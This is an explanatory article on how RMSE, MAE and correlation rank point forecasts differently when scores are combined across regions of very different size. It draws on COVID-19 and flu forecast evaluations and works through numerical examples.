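# RMSE, MAE and Correlation: Comparing Point Forecasts Across Regions of Different Size

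## Point forecasts, regions and the three measures

A point forecast is a single predicted value, such as 120 deaths in Ohio next week, rather than a range or a set of probabilities. People who forecast the same quantity for many places, such as flu admissions by state or sales by shop, usually have several methods to choose from, and they rank them by scoring past forecasts against what happened. Many rankings use three scores: root mean squared error (RMSE), mean absolute error (MAE) and Pearson's correlation coefficient. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined across places as different in size as California, Wyoming and the whole United States, and that choice can change which method comes first.

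US disease counts show the problem well because dozens of teams forecast the same numbers for the same places in the same weeks. In April 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a research lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams from universities, companies and government submitted forecasts every week, and the Hub recorded when each one arrived, so anyone can check that a forecast came before the outcome. By May 2022 the Hub held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). CDC still collects weekly influenza forecasts from similar teams, and its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers one season.

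### Regions and horizons

Hub teams could forecast weekly deaths for the nation, the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and the territories. They could forecast cases for those places and for the more than 3,000 counties. These places differ greatly in population. The 2020 census counted 39.5 million people in California and 577,000 in Wyoming, so if the disease were equally common in both, California's weekly count would be nearly 70 times Wyoming's.

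A national forecast need not equal the sum of the state forecasts. *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States* (Ma and Yang, 2021) reports death forecasts based on Google searches and past counts for the nation, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. For one of its methods, the state forecasts did not add up to the national forecast, which was closer to the observed total than their sum was. A table headed "national level" may therefore describe forecasts made directly for the nation or state forecasts added together.

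The horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches. On the Hub, a week runs from Sunday to Saturday. If a team submitted a forecast between Tuesday, October 6 and Monday, October 12, 2020, its "1 week ahead" number referred to the deaths that authorities reported in the week ending Saturday, October 17, and its "2 week ahead" number to the week after that. "1 week ahead" is a loose label, because a team that submitted on the Monday did so on the second day of the week it was predicting.

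Errors grow with the horizon. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the Hub's death forecasts from 28 models and found about 76% more error at four weeks than at one. This can affect rankings because authors often report one average over the four horizons. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, warn that scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate such an average, so they suggest also examining each horizon separately.

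### The persistence baseline

A score means little on its own, so forecasts are usually compared with a persistence baseline, which predicts that future values will equal the latest observed one. If a state had 500 deaths last week, persistence predicts 500 for each of the next four weeks. Ma and Yang list this baseline as "Naive". The Hub's version, COVIDhub-baseline, also includes a spread of uncertainty around the number.

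For the baseline, Ma and Yang took the latest count from the New York Times, which did not revise its past figures. They scored every method against counts from Johns Hopkins University, which did revise them. The baseline therefore uses roughly what a forecaster could have seen at the time, which is fairer than giving it figures that were corrected later.

Persistence lags the trend, so its forecasts are too low while deaths are rising and too high while they are falling. It also repeats reporting accidents. When a state reports a backlog of old deaths in a single week, persistence carries that spike into the following weeks, and Cramer, Ray and their co-authors traced many of its worst errors to such outliers. Even so, nine of the 27 other models in their evaluation did no better than persistence on the main score.

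### The three measures on one series

For example, a state's observed deaths over four weeks might be 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a method's forecasts might be 12, 18, 33 and 35. The error is the forecast minus the observed value, so a positive error is an overprediction.

| Week | Observed | Forecast | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
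| 3 | 30 | 33 | +3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 40 | 35 | −5 | 5 | 25 |
| Sum | 100 | 98 | −2 | 12 | 42 |

Like this report, the textbook chapter *Error measures* defines error as forecast minus actual. It notes that statisticians and machine learning researchers commonly use actual minus forecast, which flips every sign in the error column but doesn't change RMSE, MAE or correlation.

Simply averaging the errors would not do as a measure of accuracy. The average here is −0.5, which looks almost perfect, because the overpredictions cancel most of the underpredictions. MAE avoids this by dropping the signs before averaging. With e₁ to eₙ for the errors in n weeks:

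MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

For the four weeks this gives 12 / 4 = 3. On average the method missed by three deaths.

RMSE gets rid of the signs by squaring. It averages the squared errors and then takes the square root, which brings the result back from "squared deaths" to deaths:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The four squared errors add up to 42 and average 10.5, so RMSE is the square root of 10.5, or 3.24. RMSE is a little above MAE because squaring gives extra weight to the miss of 5 in the last week.

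The correlation works differently, since it never uses the errors. With f for the forecasts, y for the observed values, and f̄ and ȳ for their averages over the n weeks:

r = Σ(f − f̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The sums run over all the weeks. The average forecast is 24.5 and the average observed value is 25. The forecasts differ from their average by −12.5, −6.5, +8.5 and +10.5, and the observed values differ from theirs by −15, −5, +5 and +15. Multiplying the two differences for each week and adding the products gives 420, the top of the fraction. The squared differences add up to 381 for the forecasts and 500 for the observed values, and the square root of 381 × 500 is about 436.5. The correlation is 420 / 436.5, or 0.96. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the forecasts rise and fall with the observed counts.

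If the state had no deaths in the week before these four, the one-week-ahead persistence forecasts are 0, 10, 20 and 30. Every forecast is 10 too low, so MAE and RMSE are both exactly 10, about three times the method's. The correlation is exactly 1, because the forecasts are always the same distance below the deaths. The method is therefore much better than persistence by MAE and RMSE but worse by correlation, even though persistence only repeats the previous week's count.

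### Forecasts that come as quantiles

Many public forecasts come as a set of quantiles, values that the count should stay below with a given probability, because a hospital planner needs to know how bad a week might plausibly get as well as the most likely count. The Hub took up to 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases. An evaluator who wants a point forecast usually takes the median, which is the 50% quantile. Evaluators score the full set with the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. It combines the absolute error of the median with the width of each prediction interval and a penalty whenever the observed value falls outside an interval. Bracher and colleagues show that WIS is in the units of the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

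WIS and MAE can still lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the evaluation by Cramer, Ray and their co-authors, Covid19Sim-Simulator had 15% lower absolute error than persistence but 2% higher WIS. Its intervals were far too narrow, and its 95% intervals contained only 34% of the observed values.

### From one series to a ranking

Ranking forecasting methods for one state, one horizon and one measure only requires sorting a column of scores, but ranking them across 51 states requires more decisions.

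An evaluator can compute a separate RMSE for each state and average the 51 per-region scores, or compute one pooled RMSE from all states' forecasts. On raw counts, large states dominate both scores, though not equally. An MAE of 3 is modest in a state that averages 25 deaths a week but very large in a state that averages 2, so the evaluator may prefer to rescale before averaging, by dividing by population, past error or the baseline's error, or by using percentages or logarithms. The evaluator can also score the total across states instead of the individual states. If one state's forecast is 50 too high and another's is 50 too low, the errors cancel in the total but still count in any average over states.

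The comparison also depends on which forecasts are included, since teams join late and skip weeks. Ma and Yang therefore kept only teams with no gaps in the states and period they compared, July 2020 to October 2021. They scored deaths as raw counts, computed each measure within each state, and averaged over the 51 states with equal weight. They scored the national forecasts separately. Two of the contenders for first place were COVIDhub-ensemble, which the Hub makes by combining the teams' submissions, and UMass-MechBayes, Dan Sheldon and Casey Gibson's statistical model of how infection spreads through a population. The RMSEs below are averages over the four horizons, in deaths per week.

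| Method | Nation | Average over 51 states |
|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 1,857.89 | 82.87 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1,885.65 | 76.74 |
| Persistence baseline | 3,354.58 | 114.95 |

UMass-MechBayes ranks first for the nation, by about 1.5%, while the ensemble ranks first over the states, with an RMSE about 7% lower. The national margin is small enough that it might be due to luck, but the winner differs between the two columns even though both use the same period, source of observed deaths and formula.

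Changing the measure can shift a method's rank much further. Ma, Ning and Yang (2022), in *COVID-19 and Influenza Joint Forecasts Using Internet Search Information*, compared eight methods on weekly COVID-19 cases by state, again averaging over 51 states and four horizons. USC-SI_kJalpha, a model from the University of Southern California, ranked second to the Hub's ensemble by both RMSE and MAE. On the same forecasts, it tied for last by correlation at 0.75, below persistence at 0.78.

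## How RMSE and MAE treat large and small errors

Each error contributes to MAE in proportion to its size and to RMSE in proportion to its square. The two can therefore rank methods differently when one method makes moderate errors every time and another usually makes small errors but occasionally makes a very large one. Suppose two methods forecast weekly deaths in one state for ten weeks. Method A misses by 10 every week. Method B misses by 5 in nine weeks and by 40 in the other.

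| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 100 | 85 |
| MAE | 10 | 8.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | 1,000 | 1,825 |
| RMSE | 10 | 13.5 |

Method B ranks first by MAE and method A by RMSE. An error of 40 adds eight times as much to MAE as an error of 5, but 64 times as much to the mean squared error, whose square root is RMSE. B's single bad week makes up 47% of its total absolute error but 88% of its total squared error.

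If nine of B's errors are 5 deaths, B has a lower MAE and RMSE than A when its worst miss is below about 28 deaths, and a higher MAE and RMSE when that miss is above 55. Between those values, B has the lower MAE but A has the lower RMSE.

Which ranking is more useful depends on how the harm from a miss grows with its size. If a health department ships supplies according to the forecast and every misplaced box does the same harm, MAE tracks the harm. If a miss of 40 means that a hospital runs out of beds, RMSE tracks the harm better, but only roughly, because squaring treats a miss of 40 as exactly 64 times as harmful as a miss of 5, and nobody has shown that it is.

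### What the gap between RMSE and MAE reveals

For any set of n errors, the two measures stay within fixed limits of each other:

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

Both limits have short proofs. Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, gives an identity that accounts for the lower one:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. For method B, this gives 182.5 = 72.25 + 110.25. A variance is never negative, so RMSE is never below MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size, as with method A. RMSE also cannot exceed MAE times the square root of the number of weeks, because squaring the sum of the absolute errors gives the sum of squared errors plus cross products that are never negative. RMSE reaches this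 limit when all the error falls in one week. If B had been exactly right in nine weeks and off by 85 in the tenth, its MAE would still be 8.5 but its RMSE would be 26.9.

The gap between RMSE and MAE shows how unevenly the errors are spread. Normally distributed errors (a bell curve) centred on zero give an RMSE about 1.25 times the MAE, while method B's ratio is 1.59. *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?* (Chai and Draxler, 2014) mentions a comparison of modelled and satellite-measured nitrogen dioxide in which the ratio ranged from 1.63 to 2.29, so a few large errors must have had a strong effect on the RMSE there.

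A short record makes the ratio unreliable. Chai and Draxler drew random errors from a normal distribution whose true RMSE was 1. In five runs of four errors each, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48. With 100 errors per run, it stayed within 5% of the true value.

A small gap between RMSE and MAE also doesn't mean a forecast is good. The persistence forecasts in the earlier four-week example had no gap because they missed by the same amount, 10, every week. When an evaluator pools errors from many states, the gap widens because errors tend to be larger in California than in Wyoming, even if each state's errors are steady from week to week.

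### Means and medians

The choice of measure also affects which number a forecaster should submit. Forecasters usually consider several outcomes possible. Suppose one thinks a state will have 10 deaths next week with probability 0.6, 20 with probability 0.3, and 100, if there is a sudden outbreak, with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 22. The median is 10, because the lowest outcome, 10, has more than half of the probability. Either number is a reasonable answer to the request "forecast next week's deaths".

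| Deaths next week | Probability | Absolute error if the forecast is 10 | Absolute error if the forecast is 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 78 |
| Expected absolute error (MAE) | | 12 | 15.6 |
| Expected squared error | | 840 | 696 |
| Its square root (RMSE) | | 29.0 | 26.4 |

The forecast of 10 has the lower MAE and the forecast of 22 has the lower RMSE. Two honest forecasters with the same beliefs can therefore swap places in a ranking when the evaluator changes the measure.

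The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the forecast from 10 to 11 makes the error one death larger with probability 0.6 and one death smaller with probability 0.4, so the expected error rises by 0.2. In general, raising a forecast reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it does so as long as more than half lies below. At the median, neither side holds more than half of the probability, so moving the forecast in either direction doesn't reduce the expected error.

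For squared error, the expected score of a forecast x splits into two parts:

expected squared error = (x − mean)² + variance of the outcome

The variance, 696 in the example, is the same for every forecast. A forecast of 10 adds (10 − 22)² = 144 to it, which gives the mean squared error of 840 in the table. A forecast equal to the mean, 22, adds nothing, so it has the lowest mean squared error.

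*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly rankings can mislead when forecasters submit a summary, such as the mean, that doesn't suit the error measure. It simulates a volatile asset price over 100,000 days and compares three forecasters. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61, but the pessimist has the lowest average absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. If the statistician had submitted the median instead of the mean, her absolute error would have been 0.86.

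Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, applied this point to the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. How much it matters depends on how skewed the forecaster's beliefs are. If they are symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, so RMSE and MAE don't conflict. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a mildly skewed distribution with mean 2 and median 1.678. Rostami-Tabar's blog post *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (2026) plots a more skewed one with a mean of about 4.5 and a median of about 2.5.

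Disease counts are often skewed in this way, since they cannot fall below zero but can shoot up. A forecaster who aims for a low MAE will then submit numbers that are too low on average. In the example above, submitting 10 every week for 100 weeks predicts 1,000 deaths in all, when the forecaster expects 2,200. (For a related reason, the medians of 51 states need not add up to the national median.)

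In small regions, the forecast with the best expected MAE can be zero every week. Rostami-Tabar describes a similar problem with shop products that sell nothing on most days. Their median daily sales are zero, so always forecasting zero has the best expected MAE but is useless for restocking. A small state with no flu deaths in more than half of its weeks would also have a median of zero. If the state has 0 deaths with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, always forecasting 0 gives an MAE of 2, while forecasting the mean of 2 gives 2.4. Forecasting the mean gives a lower RMSE, 2.4 compared with 3.2 for forecasting 0.

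### Announcing the measure in advance

Gneiting writes that asking for "some" forecast and scoring it with "some" measure "is not a meaningful endeavor". He recommends that organisers either announce the measure beforehand, so that each team can optimise its forecast for it, or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and score it with a measure that suits that quantity.

Many evaluations use several measures at once, as Ma and Yang did with the COVID-19 death forecasts. For such contests, Gneiting recommends letting teams submit a different number for each measure. Quantile forecasts make this only partly possible, because they include the median, but an evaluator can only approximate the mean, which depends on how far outcomes might extend beyond the highest quantile. Computing RMSE from Hub medians therefore puts teams with skewed forecasts at a disadvantage they don't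 face under MAE.

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) scored medians with RMSE. It combined ten models of daily US cases, giving more weight to those that had recently done well, and this improved WIS more clearly than RMSE. Much of the difference probably comes from the prediction intervals, which affect WIS but not RMSE, though some could come from scoring medians with a measure that favours means. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), which predicts the waiting time until the next event in a sequence, avoids this problem by drawing many samples from each predicted distribution, then using their median to compute MAE and their mean to compute mean squared error.

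The mismatch can also arise earlier, when developers fit a method. Fitting means adjusting a model's parameters to make its errors on past data as small as possible, and the developers must choose how to add those errors up. A model fitted to squared errors learns to forecast the mean, and one fitted to absolute errors learns to forecast the median. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes machine-learning papers that rank methods by MAE after fitting their proposed method to absolute errors and every competitor to squared errors. The proposed method then has an advantage that is poor evidence of how well it forecasts.

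*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a live contest, gives some idea of the size of the effect. It scores daily forecasts of European electricity prices, demand, and wind and solar output by dividing each method's error by the error from repeating last week's values, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Number it submits | Relative MAE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-gamma | median | 0.275 | 0.311 |
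| TimesFM 3.0 | mean | 0.282 | 0.307 |
| LightGBM model | mean | 0.293 | 0.314 |

TimesFM 3.0 does worse than t0-gamma on MAE but better on RMSE. One would expect this when comparing a mean forecast with a median forecast, but TimesFM 3.0 entered the contest two weeks earlier, so their scores cover different days. The LightGBM model, which was fitted to squared errors, is a cleaner comparison because it entered on the same day as t0-gamma. It trails t0-gamma by 7% on MAE but only 1% on RMSE.

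Effects of this size matter only when methods are close. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, found that the choice of measure changed the average ranking of methods only slightly. A method that is much worse than its rivals will usually look worse on both RMSE and MAE. The two measures are more likely to rank methods differently at the top of a table, where a few percent often separate first place from third.

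### The dispute over which measure to use

Researchers have not settled on one measure, and the usual choice differs by field. Gneiting counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that scored point forecasts, of which 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error. In a survey of businesses that he cites, absolute error was more common, used by 36% compared with 9% for squared error.

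Geoscientists have argued most openly about the choice between RMSE and MAE. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE "an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error". People who see an RMSE of 13.5 tend to read it as the size of a typical miss. According to Willmott and Matsuura, it mixes the average size of the errors with how unevenly they are spread and the square root of their number. They showed this with sets of four errors whose MAE was always 2. The RMSE ranged from 2, when every error was 2, to 4, when three forecasts were perfect and the fourth was off by 8.

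In *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported* (2017), written with Scott Robeson, they argue that policymakers who read the RMSEs in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change probably underestimate how accurate climate models are. They point out that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, and they want scientists to stop comparing models by RMSE and instead report MAE with the number of errors it averages.

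In forecasting research, Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, tested measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series and also judged RMSE too unreliable for comparing accuracy across series. Their finding is relevant to rankings over states, which are also comparisons across series. But it does not support using MAE on raw counts, because the measures they recommended compare each error with that of a persistence forecast or with the observed value.

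Chai and Draxler replied to Willmott and Matsuura that a measure is not ambiguous just because it differs from MAE. The same complaint would apply to MAE, since sets of errors with equal RMSE can have very different MAEs. Ten errors of 10 have an RMSE and MAE of 10, while nine perfect forecasts and one error of 31.6 have the same RMSE but an MAE of 3.2. Their simulation also weakens the complaint about the number of errors. The upper limit on RMSE grows with √n, but for normal errors RMSE itself settled at 1.00 by 100,000 errors and remained there at a million. The complaint is stronger when errors contain rare extremes, because a longer record is more likely to include one.

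A proper distance must obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct way from one point to another is never longer than a detour through a third. Willmott and his colleagues argued that measures built on squares break this rule. Their example used distances of 2, 3 and 4, where 4² is more than 2² + 3². Chai and Draxler showed that this example applies to the mean squared error, and that its square root, the RMSE, does obey the rule.

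Their argument for RMSE assumes that errors are normally distributed. If the errors have a mean of zero, RMSE gives their standard deviation, which determines the whole distribution. They add that RMSE usually separates models better because it gives more weight to unfavorable conditions. However, they don't call RMSE superior, and they recommend reporting several measures.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that the debate over the two metrics presents a false choice. He looks for the model that most probably produced the data. If errors are normal, the probability of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the curve. Multiplying these terms to get the probability of a whole record adds up the squared errors in the exponent, so the model that makes the record most probable has the smallest sum of squares and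 therefore the smallest RMSE. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the term is exp(−|e|/b), where b sets the width. The exponent then adds up the absolute errors, and the most probable model has the smallest MAE.

The choice between RMSE and MAE therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. Hodson traces the argument back more than two centuries. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that squared error is best for normally distributed errors, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often works better in practice, because real observations contain outliers. Hodson accepts that resistance to outliers is a real advantage of MAE, but says MAE also degrades as errors move further from the normal distribution. He objects to reporting both measures by default because, if the evidence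 clearly favours one error distribution, the second measure only confuses the reader.

Hodson's rule is hard to apply to a ranking over regions, because his derivation assumes that all errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Raw-count errors from 51 states violate both assumptions, since California's are spread much more widely than Wyoming's and an outbreak that surprises a forecaster in one state often does so in its neighbours. For such rankings, it is more useful to ask, as Gneiting does, which number the teams were trying to submit. RMSE suits an evaluator who wants to add up expected deaths over a season and so needs means, while MAE suits one who wants a figure as likely to be too high as too low, which is the median.

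### Reporting spikes and corrections

Both RMSE and MAE compare the forecast with a reported count, which may be wrong. Brassington, who works on ocean forecasts, recommends MAE for real-time use, where bad observations are likely, but says RMSE might be better for a large, quality-controlled dataset when sensitivity to large errors is important.

Suppose that 100 people die in a state every week for ten weeks. In week six, the health department also reports 300 older deaths that it had missed, so that week's count is 400. Method C forecasts 100 deaths every week, and Method D forecasts 130.

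| | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Method C, counts as first reported | 30 | 94.9 |
| Method D, counts as first reported | 54 | 90.0 |
| Method C, backlog moved to its true dates | 0 | 0 |
| Method D, backlog moved to its true dates | 30 | 30 |

Method C forecast the epidemic exactly but has a higher RMSE than Method D. D's forecast of 130 was above the true count every week, which brought it a little closer to the 400 reported in the one week that dominates the squared errors. This follows from the earlier result about means, because 130 is the mean of the ten reported counts. If the task is to forecast what authorities will report, errors included, then RMSE is an appropriate measure. But the timing and size of the backlog were unpredictable, so D scored better by luck.

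Luck also affects an evaluation when a rare outcome happens not to occur. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, RMSE favours the forecast of 22 in the long run. If weeks are independent, however, about 35% of ten-week evaluations will contain no week with 100 deaths. In most of those, a forecaster who allowed for an outbreak by predicting 22 will score worse on both RMSE and MAE than one who predicted 10.

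Backlogs were common in the COVID-19 data. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* found changes in how 15 US locations reported deaths, including sharp jumps in Oklahoma in April 2021 and Delaware that July, and a sudden drop in West Virginia in May. All three methods it compared by state for combining forecasts did noticeably badly in Ohio, Oklahoma, Nebraska and West Virginia, where reporting had changed. They also did badly in Virginia and Oregon, where it had not, so reporting changes cannot explain every poor score.

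Johns Hopkins University, whose counts the Hub used for scoring, moved backlogged counts to their true dates when it knew them, but Cramer and colleagues note that some anomalies stayed in the final data. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* removed every observation that the European Forecast Hub had marked as an anomaly, along with any remaining negative counts. For cases, this removed an average of 12.1 of 92 weeks per location, or 13%. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* dropped weeks in which corrections had pushed reported deaths to zero or below. That rule catches large downward corrections but keeps upward spikes, which distort RMSE the most.

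Chai and Draxler suggest leaving out errors that are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. That filter would not remove the backlog in the example, since 400 is only four times the normal count. An evaluator could also take the median of the scores or drop the worst ones before averaging, but Gneiting warns that this also hides catastrophic forecast failures. A method that misses a real winter surge by 300 deaths has the same error as one that runs into a backlog of 300, and an evaluator can distinguish the two only by checking the reporting record.

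## What correlation measures and what it ignores

Correlation never uses the errors, so a forecaster can miss badly every week and still have a perfect correlation, as persistence did in the earlier four-week example.

The observed deaths in that example were 10, 20, 30 and 40. Suppose one forecaster predicts double the observed deaths each week, and another predicts 15 in each of the first two weeks and 35 in each of the last two.

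| | Forecasts | Correlation | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled forecast | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 1.00 | 25 | 27.4 |
| Stepped forecast | 15, 15, 35, 35 | 0.89 | 5 | 5 |

The doubled forecast ranks first by correlation, though its RMSE is more than five times that of the stepped forecast.

Correlation is calculated from how far each forecast and each observed value is from its own average. If a forecaster adds 100 to every forecast, the average forecast also rises by 100, so these differences stay the same and so does the correlation. Doubling every forecast doubles its difference from the average, which doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction in the correlation formula and leaves the result unchanged. The same is true of multiplying by any other positive constant, while a negative constant flips the correlation's sign. The correlation is 1 whenever the forecasts, plotted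 against the observed values, lie on a rising straight line, however steep or high that line is.

The constants can also differ from state to state. A method that always predicts twice the true deaths in Ohio and a tenth of them in Texas has a correlation of 1 in both states, so its average correlation is also 1.

### The parts of the squared error that correlation leaves out

The mean squared error (MSE) splits exactly into terms that include the correlation. With SD for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

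MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + SD(f)² + SD(y)² − 2 × SD(f) × SD(y) × r

The doubled forecasts average 50 and the observed values average 25, so the squared difference between the averages is 625. The variances are 500 for the forecasts and 125 for the observed values. The standard deviations are 22.4 and 11.2, which multiply to 250, so with a correlation of 1 the last term is 2 × 1 × 250 = 500. The total is 625 + 500 + 125 − 500 = 750, and its square root is 27.4, the RMSE in the table.

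Grouping the terms differently shows where the error comes from. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a machine-learning paper on models that predict numbers, proves this version:

MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + (SD(f) − SD(y))² + 2 × SD(f) × SD(y) × (1 − r)

| Source of squared error | Doubled forecast | Stepped forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average too high or too low | 625 | 0 |
| Swings too wide or too narrow | 125 | 1.4 |
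| Imperfect correlation | 0 | 23.6 |
| MSE | 750 | 25 |

Correlation doesn't measure the error in the top two rows, which is all of the doubled forecast's error. In the stepped forecast, 94% of the error comes from imperfect correlation.

That third part also depends on how much the counts vary. If the forecasts have the right average and spread, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an RMSE of 45 deaths in a state where the standard deviation is 100, but only 4.5 deaths where it is 10. Equal correlations in California and Wyoming therefore don't imply errors of similar size.

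### Why persistence correlates so well

A persistence forecast repeats an earlier count, so its correlation with the observed values is the series' correlation with its own past, or autocorrelation. Autocorrelation is high when a series changes little from week to week compared with its range over the whole record. Epidemic waves take months to rise and fall, so weeks with many cases usually follow other weeks with many cases.

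Unrelated things can be highly correlated because they rise and fall with the same seasons. When Google's engineers looked for searches that had tracked US flu between 2003 and 2007, the 100 best matches included searches about high school basketball, which is played at the same time of year.

Trends have a similar effect, which grows with the length of the record. Suppose weekly deaths start at 100, then alternately rise by 30 and fall by 10, giving 130, 120, 150, 140 and so on. The persistence forecast is off by 30 and 10 in turn, so its MAE is 20 over any even number of weeks. But its correlation is 0.69 over the first eight weeks and 0.99 over 52, because by then deaths have passed 600 and errors of 10 or 30 are small compared with that range.

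Correlating week-to-week changes instead of counts removes this advantage. In this example, the persistence forecast repeats each change a week late. It rises by 30 when deaths fall by 10 and falls by 10 when deaths rise by 30, so the correlation of the changes is −1.

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, report both correlations for real flu data. They estimated the weekly percentage of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness from March 2009 to July 2015, before CDC published each week's figure. Their model, ARGO, combines past CDC figures with Google searches. AR(3) uses only the last three CDC figures. Google Flu Trends, Google's own system, relied on searches.

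| Method | Correlation | Correlation of changes | RMSE relative to persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.986 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| AR(3) | 0.964 | 0.385 | 0.957 |
| Persistence | 0.961 | 0.436 | 1 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.875 | 0.706 | 2.216 |

The correlation of changes is good for detecting forecasts that trail the data. Persistence is 0.025 behind ARGO on correlation but 0.32 behind on the correlation of changes. The measure is a poor basis for ranking forecasts, though, because it is still a correlation and isn't affected by errors of scale. Google Flu Trends comes second on it with more than twice the RMSE of persistence, and AR(3) falls below persistence despite having a slightly lower RMSE.

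The gap between 0.961 and 0.986 is also larger than it looks. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, a paper on solar power forecasting, give the RMSE that a forecaster would have after shifting and rescaling the forecasts in the best possible way:

lowest RMSE = √(1 − r²) × SD(y)

A correlation of 0.961 leaves an error of 0.277 standard deviations after the best linear fit, and a correlation of 0.986 leaves 0.167, about 40% less. ARGO's measured RMSE was 39% below that of persistence. When every method correlates above 0.95, a difference in the second decimal place can mean a large difference in error.

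### Pooling regions of different size

All the correlations so far come from a single series. An evaluator who puts the forecasts for all regions into one calculation also picks up the differences in size between the regions. Suppose a method gets the direction wrong in both a large and a small state:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state, observed | 100 | 110 | 120 | |
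| Large state, forecast | 120 | 110 | 100 | −1 |
| Small state, observed | 10 | 11 | 12 | |
| Small state, forecast | 12 | 11 | 10 | −1 |

The method has the worst possible correlation in each state, but the pooled correlation over all six pairs is 0.97 because the forecasts and observed deaths are all at least 100 in the large state and at most 12 in the small state.

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two effects. Let B(f) be the share of the forecasts' variance that comes from differences between the regions' averages, and B(y) the same share for the observed values. Then:

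pooled r = √(B(f) × B(y)) × r between regions + √((1 − B(f)) × (1 − B(y))) × r within regions

The correlation between regions uses only each region's averages, and the correlation within regions uses what remains after subtracting them. In the example, both shares are 98.6%, the correlation between regions is 1 and the correlation within them is −1, so the pooled correlation is 0.986 − 0.014, or 0.97. The pooled correlation has the opposite sign to the within-region correlation whenever the between-region term has the opposite sign to the within-region term and is larger in absolute value. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

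A forecaster who knew only each state's size could do even better. Predicting 110 for the large state and 11 for the small one every week gives a pooled correlation of 0.99. Within each state the correlation is undefined, because the forecasts never vary.

Meteorologists ran into the same problem when they combined data from weather stations with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. On each island, the daily temperature varies randomly around a fixed average, and the forecasts are random draws from the same distribution. Three common weather scores, computed from the pooled data, still indicated skill, and they indicated more of it the further apart the islands' averages were.

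They did not test correlation, but it behaves the same way. If the two islands have averages of +α and −α and each has a standard deviation of 1, the pooled correlation of these random forecasts is α²/(1 + α²). This is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.9 for α = 3, although the correlation on each island is zero.

Hamill and Juras add that the inflation narrows the gap between good and mediocre forecasts, making models harder to compare. With states as unequal as California and Wyoming, nearly any method that gets their sizes roughly right will have a pooled correlation close to 1, so a ranking would depend on very small differences.

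They recommend analysing each climate separately. For states, this means computing a correlation within each state and then averaging the results, as Ma and Yang did for COVID-19 deaths. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, gives similar advice but warns that each subset needs enough forecasts for reliable results. Correlation is undefined for a state that reports zero deaths every week, so the evaluator has to leave that state out or invent a value for it.

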